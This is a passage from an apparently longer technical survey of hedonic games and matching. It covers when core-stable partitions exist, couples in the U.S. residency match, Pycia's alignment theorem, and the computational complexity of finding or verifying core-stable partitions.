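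This guarantee does not extend to the strict core. Suppose that 1 and 2 are friends, 2 and 3 are friends, and 1 and 3 are enemies. If 1 and 2 form a pair, 3 would rather pair with 2 than be alone, and 2 is indifferent, so {2, 3} weakly blocks the partition. Likewise, if 2 and 3 form a pair, {1, 2} weakly blocks it.

### Fractional games

If values are never negative, putting everyone in one group is core-stable in an additively separable game, because nobody can increase their sum by leaving. In a fractional game, which uses averages instead of sums, a small group of close friends may prefer to break away. Aziz and colleagues give an example with two groups of three mutual friends, where each agent also has one friend in the other group. If friends are worth 1 and others 0, each agent gets 3/6 in the group of six and 2/3 in a group of three. The two groups of three are the only core-stable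 partition, although with sums it would be the group of six.

Without restrictions on the values, the core can be empty with as few as five agents. Suppose they sit around a table, and each values the neighbour on its left at 2, the neighbour on its right at 1, and the other two at −4. Any group of three or more has a member who would rather be alone, as does any pair who are not neighbours. If two neighbours are alone, they would gain by pairing up. The only other possibility is two pairs of neighbours and one agent alone. The agent to the right of the lone agent is then paired with its own right-hand neighbour, whom it values at 1, and would gain by switching to the lone agent, whom it values at 2. Woeginger uses the same game for sums, since dividing by two does not change how agents rank pairs.

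Symmetry does not guarantee a core-stable partition either. If we divide the values in the six-agent game by the size of the group, the core is still empty, but 123 instead of 135 blocks the partitions that have no group of three. Such games may be rare, however. Aziz and colleagues report that Weese and colleagues randomly sampled 10 million symmetric fractional games of a similar kind, and all of them had a core-stable partition.

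The remaining results concern mutual friendship, where two agents value each other at 1 if they are friends and at 0 otherwise. One can then draw the game as a network with a link between each pair of friends. Aziz and colleagues prove that a core-stable partition exists for several kinds of network:

| Friendship network | A core-stable partition |
|---|---|
| Nobody has more than two friends | Groups of at most three |
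| No cycles | Connected groups, found by working through the generations of each tree |
| No cycles of length three or four | Stars, each with one central agent and some of its friends |
| Two sides, friendships only across them, and everyone can be paired with a friend | The pairs |
| Several types, and everyone is friends with exactly those of other types | Everyone together |

The result for networks without cycles also follows from the guarantee for connected groups on a tree. If a disconnected group could gain by breaking away, so could one of its connected parts, because leaving out people who are not friends with anyone in that part raises its members' averages.

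A partition into **pairs across two sides** is core-stable because no coalition can make all its members better off. In any coalition, one side makes up at least half the members. Agents on that side have friends only on the other side, so at most half the coalition are their friends, and they get at most 1/2, which they already get in a pair.

Aziz and colleagues call the case with **several types** Bakers and Millers. Bakers want to set up in a neighbourhood with many millers and few competing bakers, and millers want the opposite. An agent's value is the share of its group that is of a different type, so it wants its own type's share to be small. Putting everyone in one group is core-stable. A coalition could block this group only if every type in the coalition had a smaller share there than in the whole population, which is impossible because the shares add up to 1 in both.

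With 4 bakers and 10 millers, two neighbourhoods with 2 bakers and 5 millers each are also stable. Each baker gets 5/7 and each miller 2/7, the same as if everyone shared one neighbourhood. No division into stars is stable for this network, so the method for networks without short cycles does not work for all two-sided networks. Aziz and colleagues could not determine whether every two-sided friendship network has a core-stable partition, though every marriage market has one.

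Mutual friendship alone does not guarantee a core-stable partition. Aziz and colleagues give a network of 40 people with an empty core. It consists of five triples A₁ to A₅, five pairs B₁ to B₅ and five triples C₁ to C₅. Everyone is friends with the others in their own triple or pair. Each Aₗ is also friends with Cₗ, Bₗ and Bₗ₋₁, and each Cₗ is also friends with Bₗ₋₂, with subscripts counted around a circle of five.

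If every Aₗ joins Cₗ, they all get 5/6, and the pairs Bₗ are left with 1/2. A₁ can then join B₁ and B₅, which raises A₁ to 6/7 and the two pairs to 4/7. C₁, now left alone, can join B₄ for 4/5. But then A₃ can gain in the same way by joining B₂ and B₃. This leaves C₃ alone, and it can attract B₁ away from A₁, since everyone in C₃ and B₁ would then get 4/5. Aziz and colleagues prove that every other partition has a blocking coalition too. They did not know whether a smaller example exists. Removing one person from B₂ is enough to make a core-stable partition possible.

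If agents instead divide the sum by the number of other members, a core-stable partition exists for all symmetric values. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (Demeulemeester and Peters, 2024) derives this result, due to Monaco and colleagues, as a special case of its main theorem. When no values are negative, one can find such a partition by repeatedly pairing the two remaining agents who value each other most.

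The two members of any coalition who value each other most would have been paired unless at least one of them already had a partner worth as much or more. That agent cannot gain from the coalition, because its average value for the other members is at most the highest value in the coalition. If the highest value is negative, the members would rather be alone.

In the six-agent game, this method gives the pairs 12, 34 and 56, and everyone gets 7. In the group 123, agent 1 would get only 12/2 = 6. The core of this game is therefore empty if agents add up their values or divide the sum by the size of the group, but not if they divide it by the number of companions.

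## What happens to hiring and college admissions when people care about their colleagues?

The standard model of hiring and admissions, which economists call many-to-one matching, always has a stable outcome, even though firms and colleges form groups of many different sizes. The model assumes that workers care which firm employs them but not who else works there, and that no firm wants one worker only if it can also hire another. If either assumption fails, there may be no stable outcome.

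### One post at a time

Gale and Shapley's algorithm needs only a small change for a hospital with several posts. The hospital holds as many of its best applicants as it has posts and rejects the rest. The result is stable because a hospital h with two posts can be replaced by two hospitals, h₁ and h₂, that have one post each and rank doctors as h does. Every doctor lists h₁ just above h₂ in h's place. This is a marriage market, and any stable matching in it gives a stable assignment for the original hospital.

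Splitting a hospital in this way works if its preferences are **responsive**. In *Matching with Couples*, Biró and Klijn explain that a hospital with responsive preferences always gets a better team by replacing a doctor with a higher-ranked one or by filling an empty post with an acceptable doctor. The hospital's opinion of a doctor then never depends on who fills the other posts.

A weaker assumption is enough, namely that firms treat workers as **substitutes**. This means that if a firm would hire a worker from some pool of applicants, it would also hire that worker from any smaller pool that includes them. Suppose an orchestra with two vacancies likes player 1 best, then 2, then 3, but 1 and 2 are both oboists and it wants only one oboist. It hires 1 and 3 if all three apply, and 2 and 3 if player 1 doesn't. These preferences are not responsive, because replacing 3 with the higher-ranked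 2 would make the team of 1 and 3 worse, but the players are still substitutes. The algorithm works because a firm's pool of applicants only grows, and a firm that rejects a worker would still reject them from the larger pool.

### Workers who are worth more together

Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, gives the example of an employer who wants to hire an expert cook and an expert chauffeur. If no chauffeur is available, the employer may turn the cook away and hire a generalist who can cook and drive. The cook and the chauffeur are complements, since the employer wants one only if the other is available.

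A market with two employers, f and g, and two workers, a cook and a chauffeur, shows how this can rule out stability. Employer f wants to hire both workers or neither. Employer g has one post and prefers the cook to the chauffeur. The cook would rather work for f, and the chauffeur for g. Both workers prefer either job to unemployment.

| Outcome | Blocking coalition |
|---|---|
| f hires both | g and the chauffeur |
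| g hires the chauffeur | g and the cook |
| g hires the cook | f, the cook and the chauffeur |
| Nobody has a job | g and the cook |

Neither worker cares about the other, so the failure comes entirely from f's preferences.

### Workers who care about each other

Preferences over colleagues can also rule out stability when firms' preferences are responsive. Suppose the three flatmates now look for work at two firms with two posts each. Both firms would rather hire any of the three than leave a post empty. Worker 1 would most like to work with 2, worker 2 with 3, and worker 3 with 1. Each ranks working with the other colleague second, working alone third and being unemployed last.

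If workers 1 and 2 share a firm, the other firm employs either worker 3 or no one. Workers 2 and 3 can then block with that other firm, because 2 prefers 3 to 1, 3 gains a colleague, and the firm fills a post. By the same reasoning, 3 leaves 2 for 1 if 2 and 3 share a firm, and 1 leaves 3 for 2 if 1 and 3 do. If no two workers share a firm, any two of them can block with one of the firms.

Dutta and Massó showed in 1997 that a stable matching still exists under some kinds of preferences over colleagues, as long as firms treat workers as substitutes. In one of their cases, workers compare firms first and consider colleagues only when comparing two groups at the same firm. We can then run Gale and Shapley's algorithm while ignoring colleagues. If a firm and a set of workers blocked the result, every worker in the set who was not already at the firm would prefer it to their own, and so would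 have applied to it. The whole set would then have applied, and the firm chose a different set, so it cannot prefer this one.

In their other case, some workers are married and prefer any job with their spouse to any job without them. In 2007, Echenique and Yenmez instead allowed preferences over colleagues without guaranteeing that a stable matching exists, and gave an algorithm that finds one whenever it does.

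### Couples in the market for doctors

The National Resident Matching Program assigns new doctors in the United States to hospital posts. Since 1983 it has let couples submit a joint ranking of pairs of posts. A couple's two jobs are often complements, because a job in Boston may be worth little to one partner if the other's job is in Seattle. In 1984 Roth published an example with two couples and four hospitals that have one post each. There are 24 ways to fill the posts, and every one has a blocking coalition.

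Biró and Klijn describe a smaller example by Klaus and Klijn, with a couple, a single doctor and two hospitals that have one post each. The couple's only acceptable option is for the first partner to work at h₁ and the second at h₂. The single doctor prefers h₁ to h₂. Both hospitals rank the first partner highest, then the single doctor, then the second partner.

| Matching | Blocking coalition |
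|---|---|
| The couple at h₁ and h₂ | The single doctor and h₂ |
| The single doctor at h₂ | The single doctor and h₁ |
| The single doctor at h₁ | The couple and both hospitals |

This is the cook and chauffeur example with the two sides swapped, since the couple needs both hospitals just as employer f needed both workers. It also shows where Gale and Shapley's proof breaks down. Hospital h₁ rejects the single doctor because it is holding the couple's first partner. The single doctor then applies to h₂, which drops the second partner. The first partner withdraws from h₁, which now has an empty post and regrets rejecting the single doctor.

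Biró and Klijn point out that when every hospital has one post, the market is a hedonic game in which each couple counts as one agent, provided no couple applies to the same two hospitals in both orders. When hospitals have more posts, researchers disagree about what stability means. Suppose a hospital has two posts and ranks doctor 1 first, doctor 2 second and doctor 3 third, and doctors 1 and 3 are a couple who will only come together. The hospital can have the couple or doctor 2. Under Scotland's scheme, it would get doctor 2, because admitting the couple would lower its minimum score. Other researchers assume the hospital would choose the couple, since doctor 1 is better than doctor 2 and doctor 3 is better than an empty post. Treating each post as a separate hospital doesn't avoid the question, because it amounts to choosing one of the definitions.

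Ronn proved in 1990 that deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-complete, even if each hospital has only one post. Biró and Klijn report that the problem is still NP-hard when all hospitals rank doctors in the same order.

A couple's preferences are responsive if a better job for one partner, with the other's job unchanged, is always better for the couple. Klaus and Klijn found that responsive preferences guarantee a stable matching when hospitals have one post each. *Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Couples having Responsive Preferences* (2025) gives an example showing that this guarantee fails when hospitals have several posts. Couples who want to live near each other usually don't have responsive preferences, since a better job far away can be worse for them both.

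### Why the American programme still finds stable matchings

According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 48,050 applicants submitted rankings for 44,344 posts. They included 1,258 couples, who made up about 5% of applicants and had a match rate of 93.0%. That rate measures how many found posts, so it is not evidence that the matching was stable.

Better evidence comes from tests on the rankings that applicants and hospitals submitted. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, describe the algorithm the programme adopted for the 1998 match. It adds the single applicants first and then the couples one at a time, repairing the matching after each addition. Kojima, Pathak and Roth (2013), in *Matching with Couples*, report that Roth and Peranson tried several algorithms on the rankings from 1993, 1994 and 1995, and every one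 found a stable matching. Peranson also told Kojima, Pathak and Roth that only a few matches had failed among several dozen annual markets over about a decade.

Kojima and colleagues studied the American market for psychology internships from 1999 to 2007, which had an average of 3,010 single applicants and 19 couples a year. They found a stable matching in all nine years, although almost every couple's preferences violated Klaus and Klijn's condition. The couples caused only about 63 single applicants a year, or 2%, to get a less preferred post. APPIC (2026), the association that runs the market, reports that only 16 couples took part in the first phase of the 2026 match, and all of them found posts.

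Kojima and colleagues attribute these results to the size of the markets. They prove that the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as the market grows, provided the number of couples grows slowly enough compared with the market and applicants rank few enough hospitals. A couple may displace someone, but that person usually finds an empty post before the chain of rejections reaches the couple. In their simulations with at least 2,000 posts and a number of couples equal to the square root of the number of posts, a stable matching existed at least 96% of the time.

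The market for doctors had 1,258 couples, far more than the square root of 44,344, which is about 211. Ashlagi and colleagues found that a stable matching may not exist even in large markets if couples make up a fixed share of applicants. Theory therefore only partly explains the programme's success, which may depend on couples remaining a small share of applicants.

Biró and Klijn describe an experiment in which Biró, Fleiner and Irving tested three algorithms on random markets with 500 doctors, generating 1,000 markets for each number of couples. The table gives the number of markets in which each algorithm found a stable matching.

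| Couples | Roth and Peranson's algorithm | Algorithm designed for Scotland | Scarf's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 952 | 976 | 895 |
| 50 | 701 | 911 | 649 |
| 125 | 277 | 752 | 356 |
| 250 | 3 | 10 | 158 |

An algorithm may fail to find a stable matching even when one exists. Scarf's algorithm succeeds only when all its weights are whole numbers. Of the 1,000 markets made up entirely of couples, at least 158 had a stable matching, but the other two algorithms found one in at most ten.

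Wu, Xu and Biró (2026), in *Capacity Modification for Matching with Couples*, used exact methods on 96,000 artificial and reconstructed markets and found that 12,830 (about 13%) had no stable matching. Adding a single post created one in 96.4% of these. They also proved that if each couple accepts only outcomes in which both partners have jobs or neither does, any market can be given a stable matching by changing each hospital's number of posts by at most two and adding at most one post in total. The proof starts from a solution from Scarf's lemma and rounds its weights to whole numbers. Nguyen and Vohra had proved a similar result in 2018 with up to four extra posts.

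### Pycia's theorem

Substitutes and responsiveness restrict each agent's preferences separately. Pycia's theorem (*Econometrica*, 2012) instead restricts how the preferences of agents who could work together relate to one another, and it allows both complementary workers and preferences over colleagues.

The theorem concerns an environment with many possible states, each of which determines the agents' preferences. The agents learn the state before coalitions form. Preferences are again pairwise aligned if any two agents rank the coalitions they share in the same order, but here the coalition of all agents is excluded. In a sufficiently rich environment, a core-stable partition exists in every state if and only if preferences are pairwise aligned in every state.

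An environment is rich if its states allow enough different preferences. For any state, agent and coalition C containing that agent, and for any two of the agent's other coalitions, there must be a state in which the agent ranks C between those two and all comparisons not involving C are unchanged. The "only if" part also requires states in which everyone who belongs to both C and another coalition ranks C lower, and states that break ties. Every firm must be able to hire at least two workers, and for the "only if" part no firm may be able to hire all the workers.

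Pycia illustrates the theorem with two firms, f and g, and two workers, 1 and 2. Each firm can hire one or both workers, and each coalition divides what it produces by a fixed rule. The coalitions with substantial output are:

| Coalition | Output in state 1 | Output in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 27 | 27 |
| f2 | 25 | 25 |
| f12 | 39 | 27 |
| g12 | 36 | 43 |

Firm g produces 1 with a single worker. Alone, it produces 0 in state 1 and produces 1 in state 2. Every other agent produces 0 alone.

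Under **equal sharing**, all agents rank coalitions the same way, by output per member. In state 1, f1 ranks first with 13.5 each, and g and worker 2 form the other pair, so the stable partition is {f1, g2}. In state 2, g12 ranks first with 14.3 each, which leaves f alone.

**Nash bargaining** chooses the shares that maximise the product of the members' utilities. In the example, a share s gives f a utility of 5√s, g a utility of s, worker 1 a utility of 16s^(1/6) and worker 2 a utility of 4√s. Because these are power functions, members divide the output in proportion to the exponents, so f, g, 1 and 2 have fixed weights of 3, 6, 1 and 3. Everyone therefore prefers coalitions with more output per unit of weight. In both states, f1 has the highest ratio, at 27/4 = 6.75. In state 1, g and worker 2 pair up, but in state 2 firm g prefers to stay alone and keep its output of 1, so the stable partition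 is {f1, g, 2}.

Under **Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining**, each member's share is proportional to the utility it would get from the coalition's entire output. The shares are:

| Coalition | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | f 13.1, worker 1 13.9 | The same |
| f2 | f 13.9, worker 2 11.1 | The same |
| f12 | f 14.2, worker 1 13.4, worker 2 11.4 | f 9.4, worker 1 10.0, worker 2 7.5 |
| g12 | g 14.5, worker 1 11.7, worker 2 9.7 | g 18.6, worker 1 13.0, worker 2 11.4 |

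In state 1, {f12, g} is stable, because f has its best coalition and worker 1 would be worse off in g12. In state 2, no partition is stable. Worker 1 would leave g12 to form f1 with firm f, f would then drop worker 1 for worker 2, and worker 2 would leave f2 to form g12 with g and worker 1. A partition containing f12 is not stable either, because both f1 and f2 block it.

### What the theorem does not say about a single game

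In state 1 of the Kalai–Smorodinsky example, a stable partition exists even though preferences are not aligned, since f prefers f12 to f1 while worker 1 prefers f1 to f12. In state 2, no stable partition exists, even though any two agents rank the coalitions they share in the same order. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that if alignment fails in some state of a rich environment, stability fails in some state, possibly a different one.

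Alignment in a single state does not guarantee stability either. State 2 could not belong to a rich environment in which preferences are always aligned. If it did, then because firm f prefers f2 to f1, there would be another state in which f ranks f12 between them and all other comparisons stay the same. In that state, worker 2 would have to agree with f that f2 is at least as good as f12. Worker 2 prefers g12 to f2, so it would prefer g12 to f12, and by alignment so would worker 1. Worker 1 prefers f1 to g12, so it would also prefer f1 to f12. But f likes f12 at least as much as f1, so f and worker 1 would not be aligned.

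The flatmates' preferences are aligned too, because any two of them share only their pair and the flat of three, and both dislike the flat of three. They have no stable partition, but Pycia's theorem doesn't apply to them because it requires more than three agents. In the roommates problem, preferences are always aligned because any two people share only one permitted coalition. The theorem doesn't cover that problem either, because it requires larger groups.

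In college admissions, by contrast, a stable assignment always exists, even though a student who doesn't care about classmates is indifferent between two classes that the college ranks differently. This environment is not rich, because richness would let a student rank one of a college's classes below a rival college and the college's other classes above it.

Pycia's theorem gives a practical test for rules that divide output. Suppose each member receives a fixed percentage of a coalition's output, but the percentages may differ between coalitions. A stable partition exists for all possible outputs if and only if the ratio of any two agents' percentages is the same in every coalition they share, again leaving aside the coalition of all agents. For example, if a senior partner gets twice as much as a junior one in a firm of two, the senior must also get twice as much as the junior in a firm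 of five. If the ratio varies, some outputs leave no stable partition, but there may still be one for the outputs the partners actually face.

For a single game, the useful condition is that preferences have no cycles. A cycle is a sequence of coalitions in which each coalition has a member who likes the next one at least as much, at least one of these preferences is strict, and the last coalition leads back to the first. In the supplement to the 2012 article, Pycia proves that a game's preferences can belong to a rich environment with aligned preferences exactly when they have no cycles, leaving aside the coalition of all agents. If the whole game has no cycles, moving repeatedly from any coalition to one that some member prefers must end at a coalition that all its members like best. The same is true within any set of agents, so the game has the top-coalition property and therefore a stable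 partition.

Games with cycles can also have stable partitions. For example, the earlier marriage market with three men and three women has a stable matching but no top coalition.

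## How hard is it to find or check a core-stable partition?

To check a matching of 100 men and 100 women, a computer looks at 10,000 couples, and Gale and Shapley's algorithm finds a stable matching with at most 10,000 proposals. If groups may have any size, the same 200 people can form about 10⁶⁰ coalitions, and any of these might block a partition. Three problems that are all easy for marriage can then differ greatly in difficulty:

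- Existence: given a game, decide whether it has a core-stable partition.
- Verification: given a game and a partition, decide whether the partition is core-stable.
- Search: given a game, find a core-stable partition if there is one.

### coNP and Σ₂ᵖ

A single blocking coalition proves that a partition is unstable, and a computer can quickly check whether a given coalition blocks by checking whether every member prefers it to their current group. The question "does some coalition block this partition?" is therefore in NP. The question "is this partition core-stable?" has the opposite answer, so it is in **coNP**, the class of problems with short, easily checked evidence for every "no". The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, as the NP-complete ones are in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

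The existence problem is to decide whether there is a partition π such that every coalition fails to block π. Problems of the form "is there an X such that every Y passes an easy test?", where X and Y have short descriptions, make up the class **Σ₂ᵖ**. One can also think of Σ₂ᵖ as NP with a helper that instantly answers any NP question. Here the evidence for "yes" is the partition, and the helper determines whether any coalition blocks it. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger than either.

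If verification takes polynomial time, the existence problem is in NP. Woeginger notes that the two problems have no other close connection. For example, verification can be hard even in games that always have a core-stable partition.

Some researchers ask whether a partition is core-stable, while others ask whether a coalition blocks it, so the same result can be described as coNP-completeness or NP-completeness. Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, ask the first question and prove it coNP-complete for friend-oriented preferences. Durand, Erlacher and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Complexity of Hedonic Games with Enemy-Oriented Preferences*, ask the second and describe the result of Chen and colleagues as NP-completeness. Woeginger also asks the second question. Below, verification means asking whether a partition is core-stable.

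### Lists of acceptable coalitions

Ballester suggested that agents list only their individually rational coalitions, and proved that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-complete for such lists. Checking a given partition is easy, because only a coalition on all its members' lists can block it, and a computer can go through the lists.

The proof uses the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. Given a set of elements and a list of permitted triples, it asks whether some of the triples contain every element exactly once. Each element x becomes three agents, x, x′ and x″:

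| Agent | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| x | All permitted triples that contain x (equally good), then xx″, xx′, x |
| x′ | xx′, x′x″, x′ |
| x″ | x′x″, xx″, x″ |

If x is not in a permitted triple, the three agents are in the flatmates' game, since x prefers x″ to x′, x″ prefers x′ to x, and x′ prefers x to x″. Some pair of them, or one of them alone, then always blocks the partition. A core-stable partition must therefore place every element in a permitted triple, which gives an exact cover. Conversely, an exact cover gives a core-stable partition if each x′ is paired with its x″. Agent x′ would rather be with x, but x is in one of its favourite coalitions.

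Suppose there are six elements and the permitted triples are 123, 345 and 156. Any two of these overlap, so no exact cover exists, and the game with 18 agents has no core-stable partition. If 123 forms, agents 4, 4′ and 4″ keep leaving one another. Adding the triple 456 would give the game a core-stable partition.

Deineko and Woeginger proved that the problem remains hard even when each agent lists only two coalitions of three agents.

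At the other extreme, the input lists every agent's full ranking. If this input has length L, trying every partition takes roughly L^(log log L) steps, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Woeginger therefore thought the existence problem was unlikely to be NP-complete in this case, and posed its exact complexity as an open problem.

### Additively separable games

For additively separable games, Sung and Dimitrov proved that checking whether a given partition is core-stable is coNP-complete and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig proved that deciding existence remains NP-hard when values are symmetric. Woeginger then proved that the existence problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that asks whether there is a partition that no coalition blocks.

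Peters (2015) proved in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* that this remains true even if values are symmetric and no agent gives a non-zero value to more than ten others. The same holds for the strict core, which Woeginger's proof did not cover.

Peters starts from a problem about logical clauses, such as "x or not y or z". Each variable is either an x-variable or a y-variable, and the question is whether one can set the x-variables so that no setting of the y-variables makes every clause true. With the clauses "x or y" and "x or not y", the answer is yes, because if x is false, y would have to be both true and false to satisfy the two clauses.

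In the game that Peters constructs, a partition represents a setting of the x-variables, and a blocking coalition represents a setting of the y-variables that makes every clause true. Each clause has an agent, which values a helper agent at 30. The clause agents form a circle, and each values its two neighbours at 13 apiece and the agents for the terms in its clause at 5 apiece. The helper and these other agents give each other large negative values, so a clause agent cannot be with both. It will leave its helper only for a coalition worth more than 30 to it. Its two neighbours and one term agent are worth 31, but one neighbour and all three term agents are worth only 28. So if one clause agent joins a blocking coalition, they all do, and the coalition must contain at least one term agent from each clause.

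Every x-variable has two agents, "x" and "not x", who value each other at −10. They also have two possible companions, T and F, who cannot be together:

| Group | Value to "x" | Value to "not x" | Who would leave for a clause agent worth 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x", "not x" and T | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 10 = 10 | "x" |
| "x", "not x" and F | 20 − 10 = 10 | 14 − 10 = 4 | "not x" |

Choosing T or F therefore sets x to true or false by deciding whether "x" or "not x" is available to the clause agents. The agents "y" and "not y" start alone. Either will join the clause agents, but not both, because they give each other a large negative value. A coalition can block exactly when some setting of the y-variables makes every clause true, so the partition is core-stable if no setting does.

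### What this means for solvers

SAT solvers look for a setting of variables that makes a logical formula true, and integer-programming solvers look for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. Both can solve many large NP-complete problems in practice. Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, so Peters expects that these solvers can often find one. They need only a moderate number of conditions, because n agents have at most about n² possible moves.

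Core stability imposes one condition for every coalition, which means more than a billion for 30 agents. A program could add these conditions gradually. It would ask one solver for a partition and another for a coalition that blocks it, add the condition that this coalition must not block, and repeat. But Peters expects that finding a core-stable partition will probably take exponentially many solver calls. If a polynomial number were always enough, much of the theory that separates Σ₂ᵖ from easier classes would be wrong. Woeginger also considered Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems much harder to deal with than NP-complete ones.

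These results describe the worst case. The proofs use games built to be difficult, and the method of adding conditions could still finish quickly on games that arise in practice.

Peters traces the difficulty to large blocking coalitions. If only coalitions of up to five agents can block, 30 agents have 174,436 possible blocking coalitions, which a computer can check one by one. For any fixed limit on coalition size, the existence problem is in NP. With a limit of two, it becomes the stable roommates problem.

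### Comparing types of preferences

| Preferences | Core-stable partition always exists? | Deciding existence, or finding one | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of acceptable coalitions | No | Deciding is NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Additively separable | No | Deciding is Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Fractional | No | Deciding is Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Not polynomial unless Σ₂ᵖ = NP |
| Friend-oriented | Yes | Finding takes linear time | coNP-complete |
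| Enemy-oriented | Yes | Finding is NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| Anonymous | No | Deciding is NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Best-member, no ties | Yes | Finding takes polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Best-member, with ties | No | Deciding is NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Worst-member, no ties | No | Deciding takes polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Worst-member, with ties | No | Deciding is NP-complete | Polynomial time |

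The result for fractional games holds even if friendship is mutual and agents value friends at 1 and everyone else at 0. Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so a polynomial-time method for checking whether a given partition is core stable would put all of Σ₂ᵖ in NP.

In **friend-oriented** games, finding a core-stable partition is easy because the strongly connected components of the friendship network form one. Checking whether a given partition is core stable is hard, even though checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

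Part of the check is still easy, namely testing whether some coalition would give all its members more friends than they have now. Chen and colleagues repeatedly delete any agent who does not have more friends among the remaining agents than in its current group. Any agents left form a blocking coalition. If none are left, every blocking coalition has a member who keeps the same number of friends and gains only by having fewer enemies, so the coalition is smaller than that member's current group.

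The hard part is finding a coalition that is both connected enough and small enough. Chen and colleagues again use exact cover. With six elements, each element is represented by an agent who has one friend in its current group of 55. The friendships force any blocking coalition to contain seven agents for each element and six for each triple in some set of triples that covers all the elements. Each element agent would still have only one friend, so it gains only if the coalition has at most 54 members. An exact cover uses two triples and gives 42 + 12 = 54 members, but a cover with three triples gives 60.

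Verification remains coNP-complete even if the friendship network can be drawn without crossings and each agent has at most four friendship arrows, incoming and outgoing combined. It also remains hard if removing a single arrow would leave a network without cycles. Verification takes polynomial time if either the network has no cycles or the groups in the given partition have at most some fixed size.

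Chen and colleagues suggest that this difficulty could protect a partition, because agents thinking of leaving would have to solve a hard problem to find out whether they can gain. However, this would only protect against large coalitions, since three friends can easily work out whether they would be better off on their own.

**Enemy-oriented** games always have a core-stable partition, but every such partition contains a largest group of mutual friends, which is NP-hard to find. Sung and Dimitrov used the same problem to prove that checking whether a partition is core-stable is also hard. For example, to test whether a network contains four mutual friends, one can give each person two new friends who are also friends with each other, and put each of these trios in a group. This partition is blocked exactly when four people in the original network are mutual friends.

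Finding a core-stable partition is NP-hard, but solvers can still help. Durand and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds one from successive largest groups of mutual friends. It takes at most 2n searches, far fewer solver calls than the known methods for additively separable games. Durand and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes easy if every agent has only a few friends, but stays NP-hard if every agent has only a few enemies.

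In **anonymous** games, a computer can check whether a partition is core-stable by testing each group size s separately. Some coalition of size s blocks the partition exactly when at least s agents prefer that size to their current one. Ballester proved that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-complete.

Under **best-member** preferences, Cechlárová and Hajduková check a partition by looking for blocking coalitions of at most k agents, for each k in turn. They draw an arrow from i to j if i prefers every group of at most k agents that includes both of them to its current group. A blocking coalition of at most k agents exists exactly when the arrows contain a cycle of at most k agents.

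Under **worst-member** preferences, a partition is core-stable if no single agent or pair blocks it. If a larger coalition blocks it, every pair of that coalition's members also blocks it, because each agent's partner in the pair is at least as good as its worst companion in the coalition. If there are no ties, a modified version of Irving's roommates algorithm decides whether a core-stable partition exists. With ties, this decision problem is NP-complete, as it is for roommates.

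### General conditions for hardness

Researchers had proved many of these results separately, with a new construction for each type of game. Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, found conditions that make the existence problem NP-hard for any type of game that meets them. Each agent sorts the others into friends and enemies, and friendships are mutual. The conditions are:

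- Agents may rank their pairs with friends in any order, with ties.
- A group with enemies and no friends is no better than being alone.
- Any pair with a friend is better than a group with one friend and at least one enemy.
- Any pair with a friend is also better than a group with two friends and two or more enemies.

Three friends per agent are enough for the proof, which uses rings like the earlier one of five agents around a table, where each agent likes both neighbours but prefers one. Under the last three conditions, a ring with an odd number of agents has no core-stable partition.

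Peters and Elkind translate the problem of satisfying logical clauses into such a game. Each clause has a ring of nine agents, and three of them have a friend outside the ring, one for each term in the clause. The ring can be stable only if at least one of these three agents is paired with its outside friend. Other agents prevent a variable from being both true and false. Ballester's proof uses the same idea, in that an element outside every triple leaves an unstable group of three.

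The conditions are easy to check for fractional games, even if no values are negative. Let each agent value its friends between 7n and 8n, depending on how much it likes them, and its enemies at 0. A pair with any friend is then worth at least 7n/2 = 3.5n to the agent. A group with one friend and one enemy is worth at most 8n/3, or about 2.7n, and a group with two friends and two enemies is worth at most 16n/5 = 3.2n. The existence problem is therefore NP-hard for these games.

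This proof relies on ties. Without ties, these conditions could not be enough for hardness, because roommates problems satisfy them and Irving's algorithm solves roommates problems with strict preferences in polynomial time. For strict preferences, Peters and Elkind also need conditions on groups of three. In particular, an agent must prefer having two almost equally liked friends to having only the better one. Their result then covers the strict core too.

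Peters and Elkind applied the conditions to several new types of game, including one in which agents judge a group by its median member. But the conditions prove only NP-hardness, so they don't show which games are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They also don't apply if agents can value others in only a few different ways, because agents then can't rank pairs freely. Peters and Elkind hoped such games might be easier. Friend-oriented games are easier, because a core-stable partition is easy to find, but fractional games with only the values 0 and 1 are still Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

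### Woeginger's open problems

Woeginger's survey of 2012 posed eight open problems. Researchers have since settled at least four of them and made progress on two others:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Is it Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether an additively separable game has a strict-core partition? | Yes, as Peters proved |
| Can one verify core stability in friend-oriented games in polynomial time? | Not unless P = NP, as Chen and colleagues proved |
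| Can hikers with a range of acceptable group sizes be divided efficiently? | Yes, in about n⁵ steps |
| Does three-sided matching with cyclic preferences always have a stable matching? | No, as Lam and Plaxton showed |
| How hard is it to decide whether an enemy-oriented game has a strict-core partition? | Partly answered |
| How hard is it to decide whether everyone can be in a largest possible group of mutual friends? | Partly answered |

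Woeginger had expected the opposite answers for the friend-oriented and cyclic problems. The other two problems on the list concern games with full rankings, and groups of three people who want to be close to one another in the plane.

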